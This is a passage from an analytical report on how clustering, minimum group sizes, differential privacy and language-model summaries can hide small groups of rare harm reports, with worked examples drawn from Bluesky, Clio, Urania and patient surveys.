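The table above suggests asking for many clusters, but common ways of choosing the number often give few. One published rule sets it at the cube root of the number of texts. Khalal and colleagues used this rule for a Gaussian mixture model, which is related to k-means but lets clusters differ in shape and size. The rule would give 22 clusters for 10,000 reports, and 131 clusters averaging about 17,000 reports each for Bluesky's 2.21 million uncategorized reports.

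Another common guide is the silhouette score. For each report $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other reports in its cluster, and let $b_i$ be the average distance to the reports in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i,\, b_i)}$$

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when a report is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. The analyst tries several values of $K$, the number of clusters, and keeps the one with the highest average score over all reports.

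The silhouette score can be higher when a small group that lies far from everything else gets its own cluster. In the example with $x = 20$, the division that isolates the 20 new reports has an average score of about 0.77, while the one with the smallest sum of squares has about 0.60. An analyst who chose between k-means runs by silhouette score would therefore keep the division that isolates the new reports, despite its larger sum of squares. But nearly all of the difference in score comes from the 980 familiar reports, because their nearest other cluster is much farther away when the new reports are isolated. The small group's scores hardly affect the average. If the scores of fourteen reports in a pool of 10,000 all rose from 0 to 1, the average would rise by 0.0014.

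Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score can also leave different harms grouped together. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had a language model write 2,160 scenarios, 360 for each of six known harms (addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide). They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 15, and the silhouette score was highest at 2, where it averaged only 0.273. One cluster had 487 scenarios, with a large group about anorexia and a smaller one mainly about psychosis. The other had the remaining 1,673 scenarios, which covered most of the other harms.

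All six harms had the same number of scenarios, so the merging did not result from uneven sizes. The anorexia scenarios were the most distinctive, and separating them gave a clearer gap than any further division. The score was therefore highest for two clusters, and an analyst who stopped there would have seen only two groups. The researchers then ran k-means again inside both clusters and obtained twelve smaller ones, including clusters mainly about depression, suicide, homicide and addiction.

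Asking for far more clusters than the expected number of subjects avoids the uniform effect, according to *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017). That paper mentions an earlier suggestion to use one cluster for every four items. For 10,000 reports, this would mean 2,500 clusters. The fourteen chatbot reports would probably escape absorption, but they would be split across several clusters. The analyst would then have 2,500 clusters to look through and would need some way to recognise which ones belong together.

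### Groups in a network of reports

Some tools turn the pool into a network by linking each report to those most similar to it, and then divide the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. A widely used measure of such a division is modularity, which compares the number of links inside the groups with the number expected if the same links connected reports at random. Let $L$ be the total number of links, $\ell_{st}$ the number of links between groups $s$ and $t$, and $d_s$ the number of link ends at reports in group $s$. Merging the two groups raises modularity if

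$$\ell_{st} > \frac{d_s\, d_t}{2L}$$

Suppose that each of 10,000 reports has ten links, so that $L$ is 50,000. The fourteen chatbot reports have 140 link ends. If another group of fourteen reports is about fake customer-service chatbots, random linking would produce only about 0.2 links between the two groups, so a single link would be enough to make merging them worthwhile. The 900 reports about quarrels have 9,000 link ends, and random linking would produce about 12.6 links between them and the chatbot reports. Thirteen links would therefore be enough for the quarrel group to absorb the chatbot reports, even if most of the chatbot reports' other links were to each other.

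Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy described this problem in 2007 and called it the resolution limit. The larger the whole network, the larger the groups that can merge over a single link. If each report has ten links, two groups of equal size joined by one link merge when each has fewer than about 32 reports in a pool of 10,000, or fewer than 100 in a pool of 100,000. A group can therefore disappear when the platform adds reports about unrelated subjects, even if the group's own reports and links don't change.

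### Density-based clustering

Density-based methods group reports that lie close together and leave the reports in between unassigned. The best-known method for text is HDBSCAN, which is used by two popular programs for finding topics, BERTopic and Top2Vec. The analyst chooses a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters.

HDBSCAN first measures how crowded each report's surroundings are. The core distance $c(a)$ of report $a$ is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, where the analyst sets $m$. The software then adjusts the distance between any two reports so that reports in sparse areas count as farther apart:

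$$d'(a,b) = \max\{\,c(a),\; c(b),\; d(a,b)\,\}$$

Next it links all the reports by the shortest possible set of connections, measured by these adjusted distances, and removes the connections from longest to shortest. If a removal separates two pieces that both reach the minimum size, both become candidate clusters. A piece below the minimum drops out of the larger cluster. HDBSCAN keeps the candidates that hold together over a wide range of distances, giving more weight to those that keep many reports. It treats all reports outside the chosen clusters as noise.

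If the familiar reports again lie between 0 and 10 and the 20 new ones are all at $x = 12$, the gap of 2 is almost 200 times the distance between neighbouring familiar reports. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15 would put the new reports in their own cluster, whereas k-means with two clusters would do so only if $x$ were above 25.6. But if the new reports lay at 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 30, the distance between neighbouring new reports would be 1, the same as the gap between the familiar reports and the nearest new one. HDBSCAN would then drop the new reports a few at a time and label all 20 as noise. Whether HDBSCAN finds a group therefore depends less on how far the group is from other reports than on how closely its own reports resemble one another.

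*SemEnrich* (2026) shows both results on a large scale. HDBSCAN grouped only 66,477 of 184,535 sentences from radiology reports into clusters and left the other 64% as noise. It produced 3,216 clusters with a median size of 11 sentences and a minimum of 5. K-means, set to 5,000 clusters, placed every sentence in a cluster, and the median size was 31. Its largest cluster had 296 sentences, compared with 1,522 for HDBSCAN, which fits the uniform effect. Radiologists use many stock phrases, so small tight groups are probably more common in their sentences than in complaints from the public.

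### Noise in posts from Bluesky

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied HDBSCAN to material closer to user reports, namely posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled in 2025. The study does not show what Bluesky's uncategorized reports contain, because it clustered the posts themselves and each one already had a label. The researchers computed an embedding of each post's text, images and video, reduced it from 2,048 numbers to 5, and clustered the posts under each label separately.

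HDBSCAN classified 40% of the roughly 1.48 million posts in the thirteen analyses as noise. The table shows six of the labels. "!warn" is a general warning that moderators attach to a post.

| Label | Posts | Minimum cluster size | Minimum as share of posts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nudity | 268,376 | 1,106 | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| rude | 214,001 | 2,706 | 1.3% | 49.2% |
| intolerant | 36,023 | 299 | 0.8% | 22.9% |
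| threat | 10,958 | 222 | 2.0% | 20.5% |
| self-harm | 10,169 | 139 | 1.4% | 35.0% |
| !warn | 2,006 | 107 | 5.3% | 0.0% |

Singh and colleagues excluded the noise from their analysis of harms, which was reasonable because they wanted to describe the main themes under each label. Finding rare harms would need different settings. An automatic search had chosen the minimum cluster sizes using a score that is higher for dense, well-separated clusters, and the lowest minimum in any of the thirteen analyses was 0.4% of the posts. The fourteen chatbot reports made up 0.14% of their pool, so a group that rare could not have formed its own cluster under any label and would have been in a larger cluster or in the noise. These minimums are technical settings, separate from the ones that organisations impose to protect privacy.

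HDBSCAN did find one unexpected cluster among the posts labelled as self-harm. Its posts shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had posted it to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery, but a largely automated system had labelled the posts as self-harm. Clustering inside a named category can therefore reveal content that the category's name doesn't indicate, which is relevant to Bluesky's 1.86 million reports under "Harassment-Other". However, this cluster was easier to find than many small ones because its posts shared a picture and there were at least 139 of them, the minimum cluster size.

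The step that shortens the embeddings may also make small groups harder to find. Singh and colleagues used UMAP, which is designed to keep each text near its closest neighbours, and the analyst sets how many neighbours count. In tests on posts from twenty online discussion groups, Kardos (*Topeax*, 2026) found that BERTopic's results levelled off at about 50 neighbours and that its default of 15 was too low. But each chatbot report has only thirteen others like it in the pool, so at least 36 of its 50 neighbours would be about something else. A setting that suits large categories could therefore pull a small group towards the texts around it, though Kardos did not test this.

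### When noise goes back into clusters

A platform that has to account for all its reports can hardly leave 40% of them out of its statistics as noise, and noise reports are tedious to read. Analysts therefore often assign each one to the nearest cluster afterwards, which again lets large clusters absorb small ones.

Suppose an analyst runs HDBSCAN on the invented pool with a minimum cluster size of fifteen, and it labels the fourteen chatbot reports as noise, along with about 4,000 others. Someone who read through the noise might still notice them. If the software instead moves each noise report to the nearest cluster, the chatbot reports may all join the one about impersonation. The summary then covers every report in the pool but no longer shows that these fourteen did not fit.

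Choosing settings that produce little noise can have a similar effect. In *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents*, Arcan (2026) tested HDBSCAN on 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers with known subjects. Arcan chose the minimum cluster size using a score that rewarded agreement with those subjects and subtracted half the share of abstracts left as noise. A setting that left an additional 20% of the abstracts as noise therefore had to raise the agreement part of the score by at least 0.1. HDBSCAN often produced too few clusters, and its clusters generally matched the subjects less well than those from k-means. The noise penalty may have contributed, since larger and looser clusters leave fewer texts out, but the study did not test a score without it.

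Kardos's own program, Topeax, places the texts on a two-dimensional map, estimates how densely they lie at each point of a 100 × 100 grid, and starts a cluster at each peak in density. It then assigns every text to the most probable cluster, so it never labels a text as noise. A point counts as a peak only if no point in a small area around it has a higher density. A small group close to a large one may therefore not produce a peak, in which case it has to join another cluster.

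Topeax found 11 clusters in the posts from twenty discussion groups. It combined three groups about religion and atheism into one cluster, and cars and motorcycles into another. BERTopic found 232 topics in the same posts and left 34% of the posts as noise, while Top2Vec found 145 topics and left 35%. The discussion groups are all large and roughly equal in size, so the merging doesn't show directly what Topeax would do with fourteen reports. But if it merges whole discussion groups on related subjects, a much smaller group is unlikely to get its own cluster unless its reports lie well apart from the rest.

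Kardos regards the hundreds of topics as a fault because people have to read and label them. He reports that Topeax matched the known categories better across several collections. The measure he used counts pairs of texts that belong together. A category of 900 texts contains 404,550 such pairs and a category of 14 contains 91, so a program can score well while losing every small category. The comparison also counts any topic narrower than a discussion group as an error. Some of BERTopic's 232 topics may have been real subjects within those groups, and someone looking for a new harm would want to find such subjects.

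Users who find 145 or 232 topics too many can tell either program to reduce them to a chosen number. BERTopic repeatedly merges clusters that are similar on average. Top2Vec repeatedly merges the smallest cluster into the one with the nearest centre. Going from 145 topics to 20 takes 125 mergers, and a cluster of eleven chatbot reports would probably be absorbed in one of the first.

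## Minimum group sizes and the reports they remove

Many organisations set a minimum group size, and their software hides or deletes any cluster with fewer reports, or fewer reporters, than the minimum. Readers may therefore never see a cluster that an algorithm has found. Unlike HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, this minimum usually applies after clusters have formed.

### Why organisations set a minimum

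Small counts vary more by chance, relative to their size, than large ones. If reports arrive independently, a monthly count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. The difference is about 5% for a complaint that averages 400 reports a month, 14% for one that averages 50, and 45% for one that averages 5. A rise from five reports to eight is therefore almost no evidence of a trend. Percentages and growth rates calculated from small groups are unreliable, but the reports themselves are still useful, because five honest reports of a new kind of harm are enough to show that it happens.

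A minimum group size also saves the reader time. At one minute each, 2,000 cluster descriptions take more than 33 hours to read, so someone has to decide which ones to skip. Skipping the smallest clusters is easy to automate, but the rarest types of event can be the most harmful, as the operating-room reports showed.

The third reason is privacy. If a dashboard shows that three people in one village have complained about their doctor, the neighbours can probably guess who they are. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, says its own analysis tool has a minimum group size because rare topics might be specific to individuals.

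### Clio

The best-documented system of its kind is Clio, which Anthropic uses to study what people do with Claude (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). It works on conversations rather than user reports, and this affects what it can find. People who write reports are trying to tell the company about a wrong, while people talking to a chatbot usually want help with a task and may be the ones doing the harm.

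Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. For each one, a small version of Claude answers a question, such as what the user wants done, in at most two sentences, and is instructed to leave out all names and other proper nouns. Clio converts each answer into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means. A larger version of Claude then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster, based on 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers from outside. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings that an analyst can browse.

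The groups therefore depend on the short answers, not on what people originally wrote. If twenty complaints have little in common except that they name the same app, k-means may not group them together once the model has removed the name.

Clio deletes every cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. It needs the account minimum because one person can have hundreds of conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. The check would therefore remove a description that identified one small employer, however many people had complained about it.

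Anthropic has not published its minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 chats as an example of a possible minimum. Tamkin and colleagues also keep the number of clusters secret, because people could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity Clio would probably fail to show as a distinct cluster.

### What the 94% score measures

Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio reconstructed the topics of 19,476 synthetic chats with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the test doesn't measure what happens to small clusters.

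The researchers chose 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment", and had Claude invent narrower subjects within each and write chats about them in 15 languages. The categories averaged 974 chats each. Clio formed its first level of clusters before it was given the list of 20 categories, then assigned each cluster to the best match. A chat counted as correct if it ended up in the right broad category. If fourteen chats about an unusual investment fraud had joined a cluster about index funds, all fourteen would have counted as correct, because both subjects belong under financial planning.

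Accuracy was 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, in 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write or handle such material, and part to overlap between the categories.

They also ran Clio without giving it the categories, and judged the results by eye. Most of the groups were sensible, but a large share of the questions about geopolitics ended up under the heading "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst who read only the top-level headings would not have known about these questions, although the clusters below that heading may have described them properly. If this can happen to one of twenty main categories, it can presumably happen to a much smaller group.

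### Safety investigations and newer uses

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops both the minimums and the final privacy check. Staff can trace the results to individual accounts, so only a few authorised people may see them. Tamkin and colleagues describe three discoveries: a network of accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam, another network generating sexually explicit role-play with identical prompts, and a few accounts reselling access to Claude. All three involved large clusters or heavy traffic, so they don't show that Clio can find small groups once the minimums are gone. K-means can still absorb such groups into larger clusters, and the random sample may contain too few of their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and add that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

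Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the categories and their sizes.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies, so that a cluster could reveal only an extremely widely used tool. The higher minimum would also make harms connected with moderately popular tools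 less likely to appear.

### How large the pool must be

If 0.02% of the reports in a pool of 100,000 concern a new kind of harm, the pool contains about 20 such reports. A minimum group size of 50 would hide them even if the algorithm grouped them perfectly.

A pool of 250,000 would contain 50 on average, but the actual number varies by chance, and it would reach 50 only about 52% of the time. If reports arrive independently, the number $X$ of relevant reports in a pool of $N$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = Np$, where $p$ is the prevalence. The chance of reaching a minimum of $m$ is

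$$P(X \ge m) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For a 95% chance of at least 50 relevant reports, $\lambda$ must be about 62.2, so the pool must hold $62.2 / 0.0002$, or about 311,000 reports. The table gives the pool size needed for the same chance at several minimums. The last column uses the prevalence of the invented chatbot reports, fourteen in 10,000.

| Minimum group size | Average number of relevant reports needed | Pool needed at 0.02% | Pool needed at 0.14% |
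|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7 | 78,500 | 11,200 |
| 20 | 27.9 | 139,000 | 19,900 |
| 50 | 62.2 | 311,000 | 44,400 |
| 100 | 117.0 | 585,000 | 83,600 |

The invented platform adds 10,000 reports to its pool each month, so with a minimum of 50 it would need more than four months of reports before the chatbot group was likely to appear. These figures also assume that every relevant report joins the same cluster. If the algorithm captured only 11 of every 14, as in the earlier example, the 311,000 would rise to about 396,000.

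Sampling the pool first makes this worse, because the count then depends on the size of the sample. At a prevalence of 0.02%, a pool of one million reports contains about 200 relevant ones, four times the minimum of 50. A random sample of 100,000 contains only about 20, and the chance that it contains at least 50 is less than one in a million. The analyst would have to sample about 30% of the pool to have a 95% chance of including 50.

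Cost is a weak reason to sample reports instead of processing all of them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81. At that rate, 311,000 would cost about $152, and all 2.21 million of Bluesky's uncategorized reports would cost about $1,080. User reports are probably shorter than those conversations, which would lower the cost further.

Dividing the pool by date has a similar effect to sampling. At a prevalence of 0.02%, Bluesky's pool would contain about 442 relevant reports in a year, or about 37 a month if they were spread evenly. With a minimum group size of 50, an analyst who clustered each month's reports separately would almost never see the group, but would easily see it by clustering the whole year's reports together.

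Published figures for Claude include shares even smaller than 0.02%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) is based on 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations, and violations of the company's election rules about 0.002%. If the whole sample came from the US, these shares would be about 25 and 5 conversations, both below a minimum of 50. But Anthropic already knew about both kinds of request, and an analyst can count a known kind by having Claude answer the same question about every conversation, which isn't possible for a harm nobody has thought of.

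### Patients' comments from Alberta

Survey comments from hospital patients show what a minimum group size would remove from real text. Steele, Fairie and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Patient-Reported Care Experiences in Free-Text Survey Comments*, studied a telephone survey from Alberta, Canada, that ended with an open question. After removing duplicates, they used BERTopic to sort 41,152 comments from adults. The comments are a useful substitute for uncategorized reports because patients could raise subjects that the questionnaire didn't cover, although many comments only praised the staff.

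The most detailed of the three models had 195 topics, and 138 of them (71%) occurred in 50 or fewer comments. A rule that showed only topics with more than 50 comments would remove all 138 topics but at most $138 \times 50 = 6{,}900$ comments, or 17% of the total. An analyst who checked only how many comments the rule removed could easily conclude that it did little damage.

Many of the 138 topics may not be worth showing on a dashboard. Steele and colleagues changed the settings to reduce redundant topics, and their final model had 86. One of these was about infections patients caught in hospital, which the questionnaire did not cover. It had 57 comments, or 0.14% of the total, the same share as the invented chatbot reports.

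This topic would narrowly pass a minimum of 50. If the survey were repeated at the same size and the topic were equally common, the count would fall below 50 about one time in six. The data covered about four years, with an average of about fourteen comments on infections per year, so the topic would fall far short of the same minimum in a yearly analysis.

The health authority had also sampled its patients before anyone wrote software for the comments, phoning people until it had reached 10% of eligible hospital stays. If it had reached everyone and people had answered in the same way, there might have been about 570 comments on infections. Patients who died in hospital were not eligible, so the survey excluded those killed by infections.

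Combining topics can help a subject reach the minimum group size. If one model splits the complaints about infections into topics of 30 and 27, a minimum of 50 removes both, while a coarser model that joins them produces a topic that passes. But a coarser model can also merge the complaints into a larger topic about something else. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their preference for broad topics may have hidden rare but meaningful ones, including specific safety concerns.

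### Differential privacy

A minimum group size limits how few people a description can be about, but it doesn't limit how much the description reveals about any of them. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition that does. It requires the published result to be almost equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two collections that differ by one record, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the procedure that produces the result. For every set $E$ of possible results,

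$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding one report can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. To achieve this, the procedure has to be randomized, usually by adding noise to its counts.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a system at Google that does roughly what Clio does and meets this definition. They point out that Clio's protection depends on how well language models follow instructions to omit private details, which makes an exact guarantee hard to state. Urania calculates its cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds noise, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, and adds noise to the size of each cluster. It skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold $\tau$.

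The noise makes the cutoff less sharp. With $\tau = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the cluster sizes, a cluster of 60 conversations has a 17% chance of being removed, while one of 40 has a 19% chance of passing and one of 14 has about a 1.4% chance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is usually only one or two, so the threshold works almost like an ordinary minimum.

The summary of a cluster that passes can still omit its most important details. The language model that writes the summary receives only keywords, not the conversations. The system selects these keywords from a list of about 200, using noisy counts of how often each one applies to conversations in the cluster. In some versions, words get onto the list only if they are common enough across the whole collection to pass another private selection. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method, notes that earlier ones release only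 the categories that pass such a selection. If the list contained "chatbot", "impersonation" and "privacy" but no word for a former partner or for old messages, the summary of the chatbot reports could hardly explain what was new about them.

Differential privacy also limits how much a small group can affect a result, and no better algorithm can remove that limit. With $\delta = 0$, applying the definition once for each report shows that a group of $m$ reports can make a result at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$ times as likely. For fourteen reports and a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the factor is about 4. If a summary had a one-in-a-thousand chance of describing the chatbot harm by accident, fourteen reports about it could raise that chance to at most about four in a thousand. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is over a million, so the guarantee would hardly prevent the group from being found. Whether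 differential privacy rules out finding small groups therefore depends on the level of protection the organisation chooses.

Google has already used Urania to study real requests. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) analyses what people ask the company's Nano Banana model to draw or edit, which often involves pictures of themselves or their families. It cites earlier tests in which evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those from a system without the guarantee. Those tests compared the summaries the systems produced, so they provide little evidence about the clusters Urania skips.

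### Who gains and who loses from a minimum

People who report a wrong are often more vulnerable than the people they report. A woman whose former partner built a chatbot from her messages has reason to fear that he will find out she complained. A published description of three such cases might be enough for him to recognise hers. If people expect to be exposed this way, some will not report, and the pool will contain even fewer reports of the harm.

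Anthropic counts exposing a small group as one of the privacy harms its tool must prevent, and argues that the acceptable group size depends on the subject. A cluster that narrows to twenty real people is much less serious if it is about swimming than if it is about wanting advice on ending a relationship. This is sensible, but it implies higher minimums for the most sensitive subjects, which probably include many of the worst harms.

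A fixed minimum also hides more harms in small populations than in large ones. Suppose a platform has one million users who speak one language and 10,000 who speak another, and one user in every thousand in each community reports the same harm in their own language. If the software groups the reports by language, the larger community produces a cluster of 1,000 and the smaller one a cluster of 10. With a minimum of 50, the harm becomes visible when one in 20,000 speakers of the larger language report it, but the smaller community needs one in 200, a rate a hundred times as high. Members of the smaller community are also easier to identify, so the minimum often hides the complaints of the people who most need its privacy protection.

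How to weigh these arguments depends largely on who will read the results. Someone who reports a wrong has asked the organisation to act, unlike someone who merely talked to a chatbot. The staff who handle reports can already read each one, so hiding small groups from them adds little protection and may prevent them from noticing a pattern. A minimum is much easier to justify when results go to the whole company or to the public. Consistent with this, Anthropic drops the minimums only for a few authorised staff.

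Annamalai and colleagues found that minimum group sizes, even when layered with other protections, do not reliably keep private information out of published descriptions. Letting only a company's staff see the groups below the minimum also has a drawback, because outside researchers and people from the affected community may be better placed to recognise a new kind of harm.

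## What language models leave out when they condense reports

Readers can still miss a group that passes the minimum size, because they usually see a language model's description of the group instead of the reports. In these systems, language models rewrite each report as a short description before grouping, merge descriptions that seem to mean the same thing, and name or summarize the finished groups. A model can lose a minority cluster at any of these steps. It may restate an unusual complaint in familiar terms, merge two similar phrases that describe different harms, or write a label that fits only the majority of reports in a group.

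### Rewriting reports before grouping

*TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method used at Microsoft to sort conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot. A language model first writes a summary of about 20 words for each text in a sample. The prompt states the summary's purpose so that the model can keep the relevant details. Wan and colleagues intended this step to "normalize" the texts, and found it especially helpful when a text's wording doesn't reveal its category, as when the categories are users' intentions.

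Making texts more alike helps with common complaints but is risky for rare ones. Suppose the woman from the earlier example writes that her former partner has fed four years of their messages into a chatbot, that he talks to it at night, and that he has shown it to nobody. If the prompt asks which kind of rule violation the report concerns, a model might write, "User reports that a former partner is using AI to impersonate her and asks the platform to take action." This sounds right, but it leaves out the private messages, and "impersonate" suggests that he is deceiving someone. The model could instead have written, "Ex-partner trained a chatbot on her old messages to imitate her; he has shown nobody, but she wants it stopped." Both of these invented summaries fit into 20 words, so the model's choice of details matters more than the length limit. A question about rule violations steers that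 choice towards the existing rules.

As in Clio, the software then groups only the summaries. Suppose the model keeps the detail about the messages in 70% of such reports. If its errors were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least ten of the fourteen chatbot summaries kept the detail. But a model given the same instructions will probably handle fourteen similar reports the same way, either keeping the detail in nearly all of the summaries or dropping it from nearly all of them.

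*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, a tool that uses a model to copy important quotations from each text and condense them into two to four bullet points of five to eight words each. LLooM then separates the bullets from their texts and clusters them with HDBSCAN. The woman's report might become "former partner made chatbot imitating her", "private messages used without permission" and "distress after the relationship ended". The bullet about messages would probably join complaints about leaked data, and the one about distress would probably join complaints about break-ups. Only the bullet about the chatbot could start a new group, and only if other reports produced a similar one.

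Splitting reports in this way could help group some of them correctly. If each of the three chatbot reports grouped with the quarrels had a separate bullet about the chatbot, clustering could put those bullets with the ones from the other eleven reports.

However, LLooM can find only what is in its sample. Lam and colleagues demonstrated it on about 200 texts at a time so that analysts would have results within 5 to 15 minutes. They acknowledge that a much larger sample might produce different concepts. A random sample of 200 from the invented pool of 10,000 has about a 25% chance of including at least one chatbot report and about a 3% chance of including two or more.

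### Merging descriptions that sound alike

After summarizing the texts, TnT-LLM divides the summaries into batches. A language model writes a list of categories from the first batch, then checks how well the list fits each later batch, notes any problems, and revises it. The prompt includes the number of categories the analyst wants, so once the list reaches that number, the model can add a new category only by dropping or merging existing ones.

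Suppose the list already includes "impersonation of another person", and the model summarizes a report in the next batch as "imitation of a person by a chatbot". Because the phrases are nearly synonymous, the model may well merge them into "impersonation and imitation". But the former partner's chatbot deceives nobody, so a moderator who receives the report under the merged category may look for someone who was deceived, find no one, and close the case.

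A rare category can also be dropped in later revisions, most of which involve batches with no example of it. If each of nine further revisions had a 90% chance of keeping the category, it would remain on the final list only 39% of the time.

Lam and colleagues found this kind of merging when they gave GPT-4 a sample of Wikipedia articles and asked it directly for concepts. It sometimes put two known topics under one heading, such as "Artistic Works" for both music and "art and architecture". The later GPT-4 Turbo did not do this, so the problem depends partly on the model.

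People merge categories too. To compare LLooM fairly with BERTopic, whose topics are only lists of keywords, one of the researchers grouped LLooM's overlapping concepts. For posts about feminism, the researcher put "Criticism of feminism" and "Recognition of feminist intelligence" under "Feminism". This was reasonable for the comparison, but someone who saw only the merged heading could not tell that it covered both criticism and praise.

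Common quality measures can favor merging different reports into broad categories. Wan and colleagues measure coverage by the share of texts that the model does not assign to "Other" or "Undefined". A vague category such as "account and identity problems" takes in many odd reports, which raises coverage. LLooM's concepts covered 93% of texts on average, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic. For the posts about feminism, LLooM left 9.5% uncategorized and BERTopic left 44.4%. But one of LLooM's concepts was "Expressing frustration", which can match a post on any topic. A low share of uncategorized texts is weak evidence that the categories describe the texts well.

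As a partial safeguard, LLooM can run again on texts that matched no concept or only generic ones, which it defines as concepts matching at least half of all texts. If a concept such as "privacy violation" matched 30% of reports, it would not be generic, so a chatbot report that matched it would be left out of the next round. Lam and colleagues ran only one round in their demonstrations, so these don't show how much additional rounds would help.

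*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes a version of TnT-LLM that gives small groups a better chance of being read. It clusters the summaries with k-means, then fills each batch by drawing from the clusters in rotation. If k-means divided the invented pool into 100 clusters, one of which held eleven chatbot reports, the first 200 summaries would include two of them, compared with an average of 0.2 in a random 200. This helps only if k-means has separated the chatbot reports from the other reports. The procedure also stops after three rounds without improvement in the model's score for the list, and adding one more rare category may not raise that score much.

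### Naming a group from a sample of its members

To name a finished group, a system often gives the model a sample of its members. Clio, for example, uses 50 from each cluster. If a share $q$ of a large cluster concerns a different wrong, and the model reads $n$ members chosen at random, the chance that it reads none of these reports is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-q)^n$$

| Share of the cluster about a different wrong | Model reads 10 | Model reads 50 | Model reads 200 |
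|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% |

If all fourteen chatbot reports had been in the same cluster as the 900 about quarrels, a model that read a sample of 10 reports from that cluster would see none of them 86% of the time, and one that read 50 would see none 45% of the time. Changing the model's instructions would not help in those cases, because it can't mention reports it never received.

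Reading one such report may not be enough, because a single odd report looks like a clustering mistake. If such reports make up 5% of the total, a sample of 10 includes two or more of them only 9% of the time, compared with 72% for a sample of 50.

Platforms could often avoid sampling. A cluster of 914 reports with 60 words each contains about 55,000 words, which many current models can read at once. But a model can also leave a minority of reports out of its summary even when it has read them.

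### Minority-topic overshadowing

*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) describes this failure in k-LLMmeans, a variant of k-means that, at set intervals, replaces the average at the centre of each cluster with the embedding of a summary written by a language model. The summary therefore describes the cluster and also influences which texts it will contain.

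Diaz-Rodriguez gives the example of a cluster with two questions about booking train tickets and a request to cancel a ticket and get a refund. The summary, "Questions about booking train tickets," left out the cancellation request, which was a third of the quoted texts. The chatbot reports would make up a far smaller share of the quarrels. Diaz-Rodriguez calls this failure "minority-topic overshadowing" and considers it inherent in any method that represents a cluster by a single prototype, whether a text or an average.

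The omission could also affect the grouping in k-LLMmeans. The request for a refund is probably farther from a summary about booking than from the average of all three texts, so the software may move it to another cluster. This would help if there were a cluster about refunds. Otherwise, the request could end up in a cluster where it fits even less well.

Summaries can also hide what the reports in a cluster have in common. In another example, customers asked their bank to block or replace lost and stolen cards, and the model summarized these requests as "Questions about using the banking service." In a third, people asked in Spanish, English and French how to change an app's language, and the summary was "Questions about using the app." The clustering had worked in both cases, but an analyst who read only the summary would not have known what the problem was. Invented details may also mislead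 a reader. One summary said an app was crashing on Android, which the complaints did not consistently support. Diaz-Rodriguez presents these as typical failures but doesn't report how often they occur.

Omitting a small subject from a cluster's summary may not lower overall accuracy, which measures whether texts end up in the right clusters. On a collection of online banking questions, k-LLMmeans reached 67.9% accuracy when the model summarized 10 members of each cluster and 66.7% when it summarized all of them. These similar scores don't show that 10 members are enough to capture small subjects.

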